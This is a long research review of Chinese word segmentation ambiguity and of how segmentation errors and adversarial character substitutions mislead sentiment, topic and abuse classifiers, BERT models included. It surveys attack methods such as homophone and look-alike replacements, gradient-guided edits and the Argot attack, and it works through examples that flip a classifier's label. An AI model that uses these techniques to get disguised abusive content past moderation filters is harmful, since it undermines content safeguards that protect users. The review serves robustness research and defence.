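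Li and Hao score only the three characters ABC, or the three that replace them in the control. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so counting every word would dilute the effect of the ambiguity. Where AB is the real word, an answer is wrong only if it has a boundary between A and B and none between B and C. Where BC is the real word, an answer is wrong only if it has a boundary between B and C and none between A and B. Splitting the string into A / B / C is therefore not counted as an error, so harmless differences in convention don't affect the score.

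The test covered maximum matching, jieba, the statistical segmenter PKUSEG and four copies of BERT, each trained on a different corpus (AS, CityU, PKU or MSR). The table gives the percentage of test sentences segmented correctly, with the figure for control sentences in brackets.

| Segmenter | All templates | AB is the real word | BC is the real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum matching | 64.1 (100.0) | 82.6 (100.0) | 37.5 (100.0) |
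| jieba | 68.9 (92.3) | 71.2 (92.6) | 65.8 (91.9) |
| PKUSEG | 75.4 (90.0) | 78.4 (95.5) | 71.2 (82.1) |
| BERT, CityU | 81.8 (99.3) | 83.2 (100.0) | 92.0 (99.8) |
| BERT, AS | 82.3 (97.4) | 91.4 (100.0) | 76.6 (89.6) |
| BERT, PKU | 84.4 (94.9) | 94.2 (100.0) | 82.4 (84.6) |
| BERT, MSR | 88.6 (94.4) | 95.8 (100.0) | 88.3 (89.6) |

All seven segmenters did worse when the ambiguity was present. Maximum matching lost 35.9 percentage points of accuracy and jieba lost 23.4, while the BERT segmenters lost between 5.8 and 17.5. The best BERT segmenter, trained on MSR, still divided 11.4% of the ambiguous strings wrongly. It also made the corresponding mistake in 5.6% of the control sentences, so the ambiguity probably accounts for only about half of those errors.

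Benchmark scores were a poor guide to these results. The four BERT segmenters had F1 scores of 96.7 (AS), 97.8 (CityU), 96.5 (PKU) and 98.3 (MSR) on their own test sets. CityU had the second-highest benchmark score and the largest loss of the four, whereas PKU had the lowest score and the second-smallest loss. The network was the same each time, so the difference must come from the training corpus or the script. (AS and CityU use traditional characters, and Li and Hao converted the test sentences automatically.)

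The test is smaller than it looks, because its 203,944 sentence pairs come from only 39 templates. Each template counts equally in the averages, so one template is worth about 2.6 percentage points. The scores of maximum matching equal 25 of 39 templates overall, 19 of 23 where AB is the real word, and 6 of 16 where BC is. It apparently gets each template entirely right or entirely wrong, so for this segmenter the pairs amount to 39 tests. This is expected of a rule that ignores distant context. Changing the student to a teacher, for example, does not affect how it divides 留心机.

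### A preference for the first word

Left-to-right maximum matching matches AB before it reaches BC, which explains its 37.5% where BC is the real word. It presumably doesn't fail every time there because its dictionary, built from the MSR training text, lacks some of the false words.

Apart from CityU, the other segmenters also scored higher on test sentences in which AB was the real word. They have no explicit rule that favours one direction, and Li and Hao assume that these segmenters learned a bias towards joining the first two characters from their training text.

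The control sentences make this explanation less certain. PKUSEG scored 95.5% on the controls where AB is the real word but only 82.1% where BC is, so the BC templates were harder for it even without the ambiguity. Only maximum matching, jieba and the AS segmenter lost more accuracy to the ambiguity where BC was the real word, while the other four lost more where AB was.

The published figures for the BERT segmenters are also inconsistent for CityU, where the overall accuracy on test sentences (81.8%) is lower than both of the figures it should average (83.2% and 92.0%).

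Human readers show a similar preference, also with exceptions. Huang and Li (2020), cited by Li and Hao, found that people spend less time looking at these strings when AB is the real word. In *Do large language models resolve semantic ambiguities in the same way* (2024), Liao, Wang and colleagues had 65 adults read 80 sentences containing overlapping ambiguities and choose between AB / C and A / BC. One string, 表明早, contains both 表明 ("show") and 明早 ("tomorrow morning").

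Overall, the readers chose correctly more often when the answer was AB / C, but within each half of the strings they did better when the answer contained the more common word. AB was far more common than BC in one half, with about 141 occurrences per million words against 1.6, and BC was far more common in the other. The overall advantage of AB / C was also not statistically significant when Liao and colleagues treated the sentences, not the readers, as the sample, so it may not extend to other strings.

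An attacker therefore cannot rely on position alone. A rare real word next to a common false one is probably a better target for misleading both people and segmenters that use word frequencies.

### From test sentences to attacks

Some pairs in ERAS differ by a single character. One test template contains 留心机动的, "takes note of the motorized …", and its control has 留意机动的. 留心 and 留意 are synonyms here, but only 心 forms a word with the next character, 机. Replacing 意 with 心 therefore creates an overlapping ambiguity and the reverse edit removes it, though readers would hardly notice either change.

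An ambiguous edit does not always cause an error. Left-to-right matching would correctly divide 留心机动 into 留心 and 机动 ("motorized"). A frequency segmenter would probably also divide it correctly, because choosing the false word 心机 would leave 留 and 动 as separate words, making three words instead of two. But in 留心机处理, left-to-right matching takes the false word 留心, and the right and wrong divisions have the same number of words. An attacker would need to know how the segmenter works or test the edited sentence on it.

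Li and Hao cite corpus studies in which such ambiguities make up roughly 4% of Chinese text, so even a high error rate on them would have little effect on a benchmark score. If a segmenter divided 11.4% of them wrongly, as the MSR one did in ERAS, the mistakes would affect less than 0.5% of the text. At jieba's rate of 31.1%, they would affect about 1.2%. The real shares are probably lower, since a segmenter can memorise how most ambiguous strings usually divide.

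These error rates do not measure how often an attack would succeed. The sentences come from templates, some are stilted, including the one about the student and his friends, and in some pairs the control replaces two characters instead of one. Many ordinary sentences also have no suitable place for such an ambiguity. But nobody searched for the sentence that would mislead a particular segmenter, so an attacker who could choose among many sentences and edits might do much better than the average in ERAS.

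### Language models asked to segment

A large language model can divide text into words without training on segmented examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Segment First or Comprehend First?*, used short prompts to make models put spaces between words. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small model trained mainly on Chinese, reached an F1 of 84.2 on the MSR corpus and 86.7 on PKU. GPT-4 reached 75.0 and 76.3. The BERT segmenters in ERAS had scored 98.3 and 96.5 on the same corpora, but they had learned each corpus's conventions from its training text.

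Some of the gap reflects those conventions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may divide a sentence sensibly and still disagree with the reference. Other errors had little to do with finding words. Small models repeated or replaced parts of the text, and Qwen sometimes rewrote traditional characters as simplified ones. Converting the text to simplified characters raised Qwen's F1 on CityU from 69.1 to 82.5.

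Language models can also use context that dictionary-based segmenters ignore. The string 乒乓球拍卖 can be read as 乒乓球 / 拍卖 ("ping-pong balls are auctioned") or 乒乓球拍 / 卖 ("ping-pong bats are sold"). In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, a model used the first division when the sentence mentioned a charity gala and the second when it mentioned a shop. These selected examples show that a model can do this, but not how often it fails.

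The same researchers used the models' output to build a dictionary with word counts, which a fast program then used to segment the text. With a dictionary built from Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's output, the program reached an F1 of 87.7 on MSR in two seconds, while the model itself scored 85.9 and took more than three and a half hours. But like other dictionary-based segmenters, the program cannot use a distant mention of a gala or a shop to choose between balls and bats, so it loses an ability that helps against misleading text.

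Liao and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, on the ambiguous strings they had shown readers. They made two versions of each sentence, with a slash at one or the other possible word boundary, and compared the probabilities each model gave the two versions. The models were less accurate than people. Like people, they did better when the correct boundary produced the more common word, but the sentences that were hard for the models were not generally the ones that were hard for readers.

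Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. More recent studies test somewhat different things. *A Comparative Analysis of Word Segmentation, Part-of-Speech Tagging, and Named Entity Recognition* (Fang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with jieba and another conventional tool on Chinese texts from 1900 to 1950. Old vocabulary makes these texts difficult, but they were not written to mislead a segmenter.

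*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can tell that a sentence is ambiguous, either on its own or in comparison with another. That ability would help with 美国会不同意, which has two readings. Each sentence in ERAS has only one reading, and a model has to find it even though some neighboring characters form a familiar word that is wrong in context.

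## How segmentation errors reach a classifier, and the case for reading characters

The tests so far scored segmenters on their own output. But people usually segment text as a step towards another task, such as deciding whether a review is favourable or a message is abusive, and a misplaced boundary matters to them only if it changes that decision.

### From a moved boundary to a wrong label

The simplest word-based sentiment classifier has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, positive for words typical of favourable reviews and negative for words typical of unfavourable ones. It adds up the weights,

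S = sum of w(word) over all words in the text,

and labels the review favourable if S is above zero. An edit takes some words out of the sum and puts others in. A favourable review becomes unfavourable when

(total weight of the words lost) − (total weight of the words gained) > S.

The weights in this example are invented. The review 房间舒服，就是有点贵 means "the room is comfortable, just a bit expensive". The word 舒服 ("comfortable") contributes +2.0 and the complaint about the price contributes −1.5, so S is +0.5. For a splitting edit, an attacker replaces 服 with 伏, which sounds similar. No dictionary lists 舒伏, so a dictionary-based segmenter returns 舒 / 伏. Both characters are rare as standalone words, and if neither is in the classifier's vocabulary, the classifier receives the "unknown" symbol twice. In training, that symbol stood for thousands of unrelated rare words, so its weight is probably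 close to zero. S therefore loses the +2.0 from 舒服 and drops to about −1.5, although a human reader would still understand that the room was comfortable.

A segmenter with a tagger might keep 舒伏 together as a new word. That wouldn't help, because the classifier has no weight for 舒伏 either.

A joining edit can add false evidence as well as remove real evidence. 服务员气质很好 means "the waiter has a fine manner". Replacing 员 with 生 gives 服务生, another word for "waiter", so the edit does not look like a typo. Suppose the segmenter's dictionary lacks 服务生. Left-to-right matching then takes 服务 ("service") followed by 生气 ("angry"), which joins the last character of "waiter" to the first character of 气质 ("manner"). The classifier loses +0.6 for 气质 and gains −2.4 for 生气, although the sentence expresses no anger.

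The table compares this classifier with a character-based one that adds up the weights of single characters. The table leaves out units with zero weight in both versions of a review.

| Review | Word-based score | Character-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable room, original | 舒服 +2.0, 就是 −0.2, 有点 −0.5, 贵 −0.8: **+0.5** | 舒 +1.5, 服 +0.3, 就 −0.1, 点 −0.3, 贵 −0.8: **+0.6** |
| 服 replaced with 伏 | two unknowns 0, 就是 −0.2, 有点 −0.5, 贵 −0.8: **−1.5** | 舒 +1.5, 伏 0, 就 −0.1, 点 −0.3, 贵 −0.8: **+0.3** |
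| Waiter's manner, original | 气质 +0.6, 很 +0.1, 好 +1.2: **+1.9** | 服 +0.3, 气 −0.2, 质 +0.3, 好 +1.2: **+1.6** |
| 员 replaced with 生 | 生气 −2.4, one unknown 0, 很 +0.1, 好 +1.2: **−1.1** | 服 +0.3, 生 −0.1, 气 −0.2, 质 +0.3, 好 +1.2: **+1.5** |

The character-based classifier loses only the character that the attacker replaced. In the first review, 舒 remains and provides most of the evidence because it often occurs in words for comfort. But the attacker could instead replace 舒 with a character that sounds the same, such as 书 ("book"). The character-based score would then fall to −0.9, and that classifier's label would change too.

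The sums show only how a segmentation error can affect a classifier's score. Neural classifiers do more than add weights. An unknown symbol can change how the network processes the words around it, and a character-based network can learn that 生 followed by 气 often means anger, even though no segmenter has joined them. A longer review with several favourable words would also start from a higher score, so the same edit might not change its label.

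Segmentation errors do less harm if they are consistent, because the classifier can learn weights for the pieces of a word that is always split the same way. Li, Hagiwara and colleagues, in *Comparison of the Impact of Word Segmentation on Name Tagging*, found it crucial to use the same segmentation settings in training and testing when a program looks for names in Chinese and Japanese text. An attacker breaks this consistency by producing pieces that were rare or absent in the training data. The same researchers found that a character-based program could beat word-based ones in Chinese, though not in Japanese, and attributed the Chinese result to the limited accuracy of Chinese segmenters. Ji, Lu and colleagues found that segmentation errors also greatly affected the extraction of technical terms from Chinese text, and that a character-based method did much better.

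### The case for dropping the segmenter

Meng and colleagues made the broadest case against word segmentation. They compared word-based and character-based networks on language modelling (predicting the next word), translation, sentence matching (deciding whether two sentences share a meaning or intention) and text classification. Each time, they used the same kind of network for words and characters and tuned important settings, such as the learning rate, by systematic search. They segmented the text with jieba, and two other segmenters gave similar results in language modelling.

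The table gives the main scores. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human translations, so higher is better. The translation rows show scores for the stronger of the two systems tested.

| Task | Measure | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Perplexity | 182.1 | 170.9 |
| Translation, Chinese to English | BLEU | 36.51 | 37.14 |
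| Translation, English to Chinese | BLEU | 42.04 | 45.17 |
| Sentence matching, LCQMC | Accuracy (%) | 83.09 | 84.43 |
| Sentence matching, BQ | Accuracy (%) | 79.29 | 82.19 |
| News topics, ChinaNews | Accuracy (%) | 91.85 | 91.80 |
| News topics, Ifeng | Accuracy (%) | 84.86 | 85.95 |
| Restaurant reviews, good or bad | Accuracy (%) | 78.40 | 78.76 |
| Product reviews, good or bad | Accuracy (%) | 91.89 | 92.05 |
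| Product reviews, one to five stars | Accuracy (%) | 53.37 | 54.18 |

Character-based models did better than word-based models in every comparison except ChinaNews, where they were 0.05 points behind. The advantage was largest in translation into Chinese, where a word-based system also has to produce words and may produce the unknown symbol. A subword system scored 44.35 on this task, between the word-based and character-based systems. The differences were small in classification, the task that matters most here. For example, character-based models were 0.16 points ahead at sorting product reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

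One of Meng and colleagues' language-modelling experiments helps explain the result. They built a network that kept jieba's word boundaries but calculated each word's vector from its characters alone. Its perplexity was 171.6, almost the same as the character-based network's 170.9. When they added a separately learned vector for each word, perplexity rose to between 175.7 and 177.1. The boundaries themselves therefore had little effect, and having to learn a vector for every word made the model worse.

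They then tested three explanations for why this is hard.

The first was sparse data. They replaced every unit below a chosen frequency with the unknown symbol and varied the cut-off. Both kinds of network did badly when all units were kept. The character-based network did best with a cut-off of 5, which left 1,432 characters, and the word-based network with a cut-off of 50, which left 1,355 words. With a word list that short, an edit that splits a word will probably produce unknown symbols unless the pieces are common words.

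To test the effect of out-of-vocabulary words, they removed every sentence containing one from the training, validation and test data. As they raised the cut-off and removed more sentences, the gap between the two networks narrowed. The word-based network kept improving despite having less training data, while the character-based one improved slightly at first, then got steadily worse. This is good evidence that unknown words cause part of the word-based network's disadvantage.

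Overfitting means learning patterns in the training text that do not hold elsewhere. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is a common remedy. On BQ, the word-based network needed a higher dropout rate than the character-based one (0.5 against 0.3). Even at its best rate, it reached 80.65% accuracy, slightly below the 80.82% that the character-based network reached without dropout.

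Correct segmentation can also hide useful evidence. In one BQ sentence pair, one sentence uses 利息费用 ("interest expense") and the other uses 利息 ("interest"). The word-based network treated these as unrelated words and failed to match them, whereas the character-based one could match the two characters they share.

In *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Si, Zhang and colleagues later found much the same for BERT-style models. They added a segmenter to three tokenizers and trained a new model with each. Average accuracy on seven tasks changed by −0.30, −0.24 and +0.16 points, so the segmenter brought no real gain.

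Meng and colleagues ran all of these experiments on ordinary text, without an attacker. The claim that character-based models should withstand edits better is an inference from two points: edits create unknown words, and unknown words hurt word-based models most. In the closest test of this, networks trained on restaurant reviews had to classify product reviews. Of the product reviews, 11.79% contained an unknown word for the word-based network, and 0.56% contained an unknown character for the character-based one. Accuracy was 81.28% with words and 83.33% with characters. But the product reviews weren't written to mislead a classifier, and an attacker who knows that a model takes characters as input will look for the characters it depends on.

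Li, Du and colleagues (2020) relied on this inference when designing *TextShield*, a defence for classifiers that detect abusive and pornographic messages. They chose character vectors because out-of-vocabulary words affect word vectors most, and they expected this to make a classifier less robust. They did not test a word-based version.

### Character-based BERT under attack

The usual Chinese BERT is character-based, so it has no segmenter to attack. Wang and Li (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, showed that it is still vulnerable to adversarial edits. They trained one BERT classifier to sort news titles into 14 topics and another to sort descriptions of financial WeChat accounts into 11 types, and attacked both by replacing characters.

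Their attack uses the vectors that BERT assigns to characters. It adds a small shift e to the vectors of a text and then replaces each character with the one whose vector lies nearest to the shifted point. If the shift is small, most characters stay the same. To find a good shift, the program repeatedly adjusts e to reduce

size of e + c × max(score of the true label − best score of any other label, −κ).

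The first term keeps the number of replacements low. The second falls as a wrong label's score rises relative to the true label's, until the wrong label leads by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack requires full access to the classifier's internal values.

On 1,000 news titles, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 0% with an average of 1.58 characters replaced. On the WeChat descriptions, which have about 94 characters each, it fell from 88.6% to 0% with 2.57 replacements. When Wang and Li instead replaced characters at random, two replacements changed the label of only 4% of the titles, and three changed the label of 0.6% of the descriptions. The classifiers could therefore tolerate typical random errors but not well-chosen edits, so their accuracy on ordinary or noisy text is a poor guide to their accuracy under attack.

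In one title about youths who killed a shop's female owner, the attack replaced 女 ("female") with the surname 庾 (Yu), and the classifier changed its answer from society news to entertainment news. In the training data, the surname appeared only in entertainment news, as part of a celebrity's name. Wang and Li suspect that the classifier relied on such characters without understanding the sentence. The invented classifier above had the same weakness because its score depended so heavily on 舒.

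Ten native speakers checked 50 altered WeChat descriptions and 50 unaltered ones, choosing between the true label and a false one. They were right on 80% of the altered descriptions and 84% of the unaltered ones. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the meaning evidently survived. But they didn't check the news titles, where a single character matters more because the text is shorter. Some of the replacements in those titles may change the meaning. One changed "bond market" to "Hong Kong market" and moved the title from financial news to stock news, a label a reader might accept.

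An attacker without access to a classifier can prepare the edits on a similar one. When Wang and Li tested their altered texts on other BERT classifiers, accuracy was 56.9% on the titles and 55.2% on the descriptions. When the edits aimed at one specific wrong label, accuracy was 49.1% on the titles and 14.3% on the descriptions.

*Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* also reports that replacements of characters, words and longer pieces all misled strong Chinese BERT classifiers, though people found the character replacements harder to understand.

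Ordinary users also defeat character-based classifiers, without access to their internal values. Li, Du and colleagues collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic messages that people had disguised on social media, for instance by replacing 色情 ("porn") with 涩情, which sounds the same. Their two undefended classifiers, which apparently took characters as input, were 86% to 90% accurate on ordinary test messages but recognised fewer than half of the disguised ones, even when only one word was disguised. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the ordinary test also included harmless messages.

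Later defences are meant to repair this weakness without returning to word-level input. *RoChBert* (2022) gives a BERT classifier information about which characters sound or look alike, and *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (2024) does something similar. Both papers report better resistance to attacks.

This evidence refutes the claim that a character-based classifier is safe. But Wang and Li did not test their attack on a word-based classifier, so the evidence does not show that a character-based classifier is as vulnerable as a word-based one.

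### Words and characters under the same attack

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the direct comparison in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*. Their attack, Argot, finds the most important parts of a text and tries five kinds of edit on them: replacing a character or word with one that sounds similar, replacing a character with one that looks similar, splitting a character into its components, shuffling the characters within a word, and substituting a synonym. It keeps the most damaging version and repeats until the label changes.

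The attacks targeted two kinds of neural network, a CNN (which detects short patterns) and an LSTM (which processes text in order), each in a word-based and a character-based version. All four classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 89% or 90% accuracy. In one setting, the attacker knew the classifier's internal values; in the other, the attacker could only submit texts and see the label and its confidence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, after the comma, the average share of characters changed.

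| Classifier | Internal values known | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, characters | 99.73%, 10% | 93.73%, 14% |
| CNN, words | 97.88%, 13% | 98.31%, 9% |
| LSTM, characters | 99.93%, 10% | 99.73%, 13% |
| LSTM, words | 98.99%, 12% | 99.05%, 9% |

Nearly every attack succeeded, so the number of edits is more informative than the success rate. An attacker limited to queries needed fewer edits against word-based classifiers than against character-based ones. An attacker who knew the classifier's internal values needed fewer against the character-based ones, even though Argot could not use shuffling against them in that setting. This is possibly because the attack then ranked single characters and could pick out the most damaging one, whereas against the word-based classifiers it ranked whole words.

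The clearest difference came when the attacker had to move a news article into a chosen wrong category. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the CNNs on all 20 pairs of original and target category among five categories. With access to the models' internal values, the attack changed an average of 4.4% of the characters for the word-based CNN and 10.9% for the character-based one. With queries only, it changed 4.8% and 19.8%, or roughly 48 and nearly 200 characters in an article of average length (about 1,000 characters). The character-based classifier was harder to mislead, but both took far more than the single edit that could move a word boundary.

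Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that character-based classifiers are generally more robust than word-based ones. They speculate that Argot's edits break the segmentation and so produce more unknown words. Shuffling made up a larger share of the successful edits against word-based classifiers, which fits this explanation because shuffling can turn a known word into an unknown one without changing which characters it contains. But they did not count the moved boundaries or the unknown words, and similar-sounding characters would damage a word-based classifier even if the segmenter put every boundary in the right place. Their results on reviews also contradict the general conclusion whenever the attacker knows the classifier's internal values.

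They also attacked five BERT-type classifiers, using only queries. Between 77% and 81% of the attacks succeeded, but they changed 32% to 39% of the characters, far more than the one or two that Wang and Li needed. But Wang and Li used the classifier's internal values, could substitute any character whether or not it resembled the original, and sorted short titles into 14 topics instead of reviews into two classes. Neither experiment included a word-based BERT, so they can't show whether reading words would have been worse.

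Tests with random errors allow tighter control. Si and colleagues trained BERT-style models that differed only in their tokenizer, then replaced characters in the test data with others of the same sound. With 15% of the characters replaced, accuracy on news titles fell from 64.10% to 58.96% for the character-based model and from 64.09% to 57.75% for the subword model. With 37.5% replaced, both models' accuracy was about 25%. These results were similar, but the two models also received similar input. The subword tokenizer divided an average title of 22.0 characters into 20.1 pieces, so most of its pieces must have been single characters. A third tokenizer converted every character to its pronunciation. Replacing a character with another of the same sound therefore left that model's input unchanged, and its accuracy stayed at 63.28%.

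Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, extended this kind of comparison to 14 language models with about a billion parameters each, identical except for their tokenizers. They tested the models on simple questions containing typos, missing characters and similar noise. In the four non-English languages, including Chinese, the models lost an average of 21% of their original accuracy. A model that read single bytes, which are smaller than Chinese characters, lost 18%. Altıntaş and colleagues explain that noise breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces for a subword model but changes only a few bytes for a byte-level one. However, two of the subword models also lost only 18%, so small units gave at most a slight advantage. The test also didn't use errors chosen to mislead a particular model.

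## The case for giving character models word boundaries

If a character-based model learns to group characters into words internally, it can also group the wrong ones. Removing the segmenter would then hide the segmentation error rather than prevent it. Li and Hao take this view in reply to Meng and colleagues, who had argued for dropping the segmenter. They say that a model with no information about word boundaries is highly vulnerable to implicit garden-path errors, and they propose supplying that information in training.

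### Words inside a character-based model

*Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?* (Wang, Cui and Zhang, 2020) examines the standard Chinese BERT, which has 12 layers. Each layer recalculates every character's vector from the vectors in the layer below. Each layer also has 12 heads, and each head has its own set of attention weights, which determine how much each character contributes to another's new vector.

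In one head of the third layer, the first character of a word gave an average of 64.7% of its attention to the last character of the same word, compared with 3.8% if attention were spread evenly over the sentence. This head apparently treats characters that begin a word differently from the rest. The last character of a word is usually the next character, but a general preference for the next character does not seem to explain the 64.7%, because no head in that layer gave the next character more than 31.5% on average.

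Wang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to predict the labels B, M, E and S from BERT's vectors, leaving BERT unchanged. On the MSR corpus, the classifier's F1 rose from 79.0 with vectors from the first layer to 89.7 with vectors from the seventh, then fell to 87.4 with those from the last. Across five corpora, the middle layers gave scores between 88 and 92, while specialised neural segmenters reached 96 to 97. BERT's vectors therefore contain much of the information needed to find words, although its training data did not mark word boundaries. However, a later classifier need not use that information. Training BERT beforehand to label parts of speech raised the segmentation score by 1.9 points, while training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered the score by 1.3.

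Attention can also link characters across a true word boundary. *AMBERT* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2020) gives the example 商店里的乒乓球拍卖完了, "the table tennis bats in the shop are sold out". In the first layer of a character-based BERT, 拍 attended strongly to 卖, with which it forms the false word 拍卖 ("auction"). In 南京市长江大桥, "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge", 长 attended strongly to 市, and 市长 means "mayor". These are selected examples from the lowest layer. Higher layers may correct such links using the rest of the sentence, so one has to check the model's final answer to find out whether a false word matters.

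### Does the false word change the sentiment?

ERAS makes this possible because the false word in each test sentence has a different sentiment from the real one. In 学生留心机处理友人, the real word 心机 ("guile") is unfavourable and the false word 留心 ("take note of") is favourable. The control sentence doesn't contain 留心, so a classifier that implicitly forms this word should rate the test sentence as more favourable than the control.

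Li and Hao therefore compare the two scores. The classifier is wrong if the test sentence scores higher when the real word is unfavourable, or lower when the real word is favourable. A classifier that ignored the false word would still score the two sentences slightly differently, because their wording differs. But the test sentence should score higher about half the time, so the ideal accuracy is 50%, not 100%.

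A classifier could also reach 50% by making many garden-path errors and an equal number of errors in the other direction. To separate these cases, Li and Hao hide one character and run the classifier again. They choose the character that belongs to the false word but not the real one, here 留, and hide the character in the same position in the control sentence. This removes 留心 but leaves 心机 intact. If the two scores then move closer together, Li and Hao attribute the original error to the false word. They define the garden-path error rate as

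(100% − accuracy) × share of errors attributed to the false word.

RoBERTa-110M, a publicly available sentiment classifier that has 110 million parameters and reads single characters, was wrong on 58.3% of pairs. The masking test attributed 77.9% of those errors to the false word, so the garden-path error rate was 45.4% (58.3% × 77.9%). Two larger classifiers that also read single characters, with 330 million and 1.3 billion parameters, had rates of 38.0% and 41.8%.

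The size of the change in score is more direct evidence. A favourable false word in an unfavourable sentence raised RoBERTa-110M's score by an average of 18.7 points over the control, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a BERT classifier that Li and Hao trained on sentiment alone, the increase was 27.6 points. Unfavourable false words in favourable sentences had much less effect. They lowered RoBERTa-110M's score by 6.3 points, while the BERT classifier's score rose by 3.3. Only 39 templates were divided among four combinations of sentiment, so a few unusual sentences could account for this asymmetry.

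For comparison, Li and Hao estimated a human error rate of 8.7% from the native speakers' rankings. The speakers ranked both sentences the same in 81.5% of pairs. In 9.8%, they ranked the test sentence further in the direction of the real word's sentiment, and in the remaining 8.7%, they ranked it further in the opposite direction. A classifier's scores almost never tie, so Li and Hao assumed that half of the tied pairs would have counted as correct, which gives an accuracy of 81.5/2 + 9.8, or about 50.6%. They attributed all of the 8.7%, but none of the ties, to the false word.

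The human figure is therefore not strictly comparable with the others. A tiny difference between two scores can count as a garden-path error for a classifier, but a person who noticed so small a difference would probably have ranked the sentences equally. Nobody ran the masking test on people either.

Li and Hao found that character-based sentiment classifiers are vulnerable to false words, but they did not test a word-based classifier, so their results cannot show that adding a segmenter would make character-based classifiers safer. Jieba would have given a word-based classifier the wrong segmentation in 31.1% of the test sentences.

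### Two ways to teach word boundaries

Whole word masking adds word boundaries to BERT's initial training, in which the network predicts hidden characters. Standard training might hide 预 in 预测 ("predict") and leave 测 visible, which makes the missing character easy to predict. Whole word masking hides both, so the network must predict the word from the rest of the sentence. *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) used an automatic segmenter to find the words in the training text. The segmenter's mistakes can therefore affect what the network learns, but the finished model runs without a segmenter.

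The benefit is small on ordinary text. When Cui and colleagues continued training the official BERT with this method, average accuracy over ten runs on the sentiment test set ChnSentiCorp rose from 94.7% to 95.0%. *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained by hiding characters, whole words or a mixture, and found that they performed comparably on sentence-level tasks.

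Joint segmentation training adds the boundaries later, by teaching the network to classify sentiment and divide text into words at the same time. The vectors it uses for sentiment must therefore also help it find words. Li and Hao used the MSR corpus for the segmentation task.

The table compares the BERT classifiers they trained. The last two columns give accuracy on ordinary sentiment test sets. All figures are percentages.

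| Training | ERAS accuracy (ideal 50) | Errors attributed to the false word | Garden-path error rate | ASAP | ChnSentiCorp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 49.5 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 97.6 | 95.4 |
| Whole word masking | 50.8 | 66.2 | 32.6 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| Joint segmentation training | 41.3 | 40.3 | 23.7 | 97.2 | 95.5 |
| Both | 59.8 | 46.8 | 18.8 | 97.0 | 95.5 |

Joint training reduced the garden-path error rate by 12.3 points without whole word masking and by 13.8 points with it. Whole word masking alone reduced it by only 3.4 points. That comparison is also less controlled, because the two networks with whole word masking started from a different pretrained BERT, and other differences in pretraining may have affected the result.

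These rates probably overstate how often false words caused the classifiers' errors. Masking a character can bring two scores closer by chance. If this happened for half the errors of a classifier that was unaffected by the false word, that classifier would still have a garden-path error rate of 25%.

By a rough estimate from Li and Hao's figures, masking brought the scores of a pair closer for 71% of the sentiment-only model's errors but only 24% of its correct answers, which is what one would expect if false words caused many of the errors. The model had been wrong on 74.9% of the pairs whose scores moved closer, and these wrong pairs made up 36.0% of all pairs. Scores therefore moved closer in about 48% of all pairs (36.0 / 0.749). Subtracting the 36.0% leaves about 12% of all pairs that the model had got right, or about 24% of its correct pairs.

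The same calculation for joint training gives 40% of errors and about 68% of correct answers. Masking no longer helped most on the pairs the model got wrong, so much of the remaining 23.7% may be due to chance.

Whole word masking reduced the changes in score more than joint training did, although joint training did better on the other measure. For unfavourable sentences with a favourable false word, the average rise of 27.6 points fell to 11.0 with whole word masking and to 20.3 with joint training. With both methods, the rise disappeared (the test sentences scored 0.6 points lower than the controls). The combination did best on both measures.

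Li and Hao also report that joint training moved ERAS accuracy away from the ideal 50%. It fell from 49.5% to 41.3% without whole word masking and rose from 50.8% to 59.8% with it. They interpret this as a sign that other kinds of error became more common and outweighed the benefit, but such changes could be accidental. A classifier that ignores the false word may still consistently choose one wording in a template over the other, and so get nearly every pair from that template right or nearly every pair wrong. With 39 templates, its overall accuracy would then typically differ from 50% by about 8 points.

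On ordinary text, joint training lowered accuracy on ASAP by only 0.4 or 0.5 points and slightly raised it on ChnSentiCorp. Across all seven classifiers, including the three that Li and Hao did not train, those with higher accuracy on ASAP tended to have higher garden-path error rates. A developer who chose a classifier by its ordinary test score might therefore choose one that false words mislead more often.

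### Reading several divisions at once

A model can also receive words without relying on a single segmentation. In a lattice model, the input includes every dictionary word in the text, even words that overlap and so could not belong to the same segmentation. The model learns how much weight to give each word.

Zhang and Yang (2018), in *Chinese NER Using Lattice LSTM*, applied this idea to named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations. An LSTM reads a text one character at a time and updates an internal memory. At each character, Zhang and Yang's version combines information from that character with information from every dictionary word that ends there:

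new memory = a₀ × character information + sum of a(w) × information from word w.

The weights add up to 1, and the network calculates them from the characters and words it has processed. In 南京市长江大桥, it can use 市长 ("mayor") when it reaches 长 and 长江 ("Yangtze River") when it reaches 江, so it never has to discard one of the words before processing the rest of the sentence.

Zhang and Yang also measured how much segmentation errors hurt word-based models. With the reference segmentation, their best word-based model reached an F1 of 75.77 on OntoNotes, a collection of annotated text. With an automatic segmenter, it fell to 71.70, about the same as the best character-based model (71.81). The lattice model, which needs no segmenter, reached 73.88. Using words therefore helped when the boundaries were right, but segmentation errors cancelled the advantage. The loss may be smaller in sentiment classification,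 where a model doesn't have to find the exact start and end of a name.

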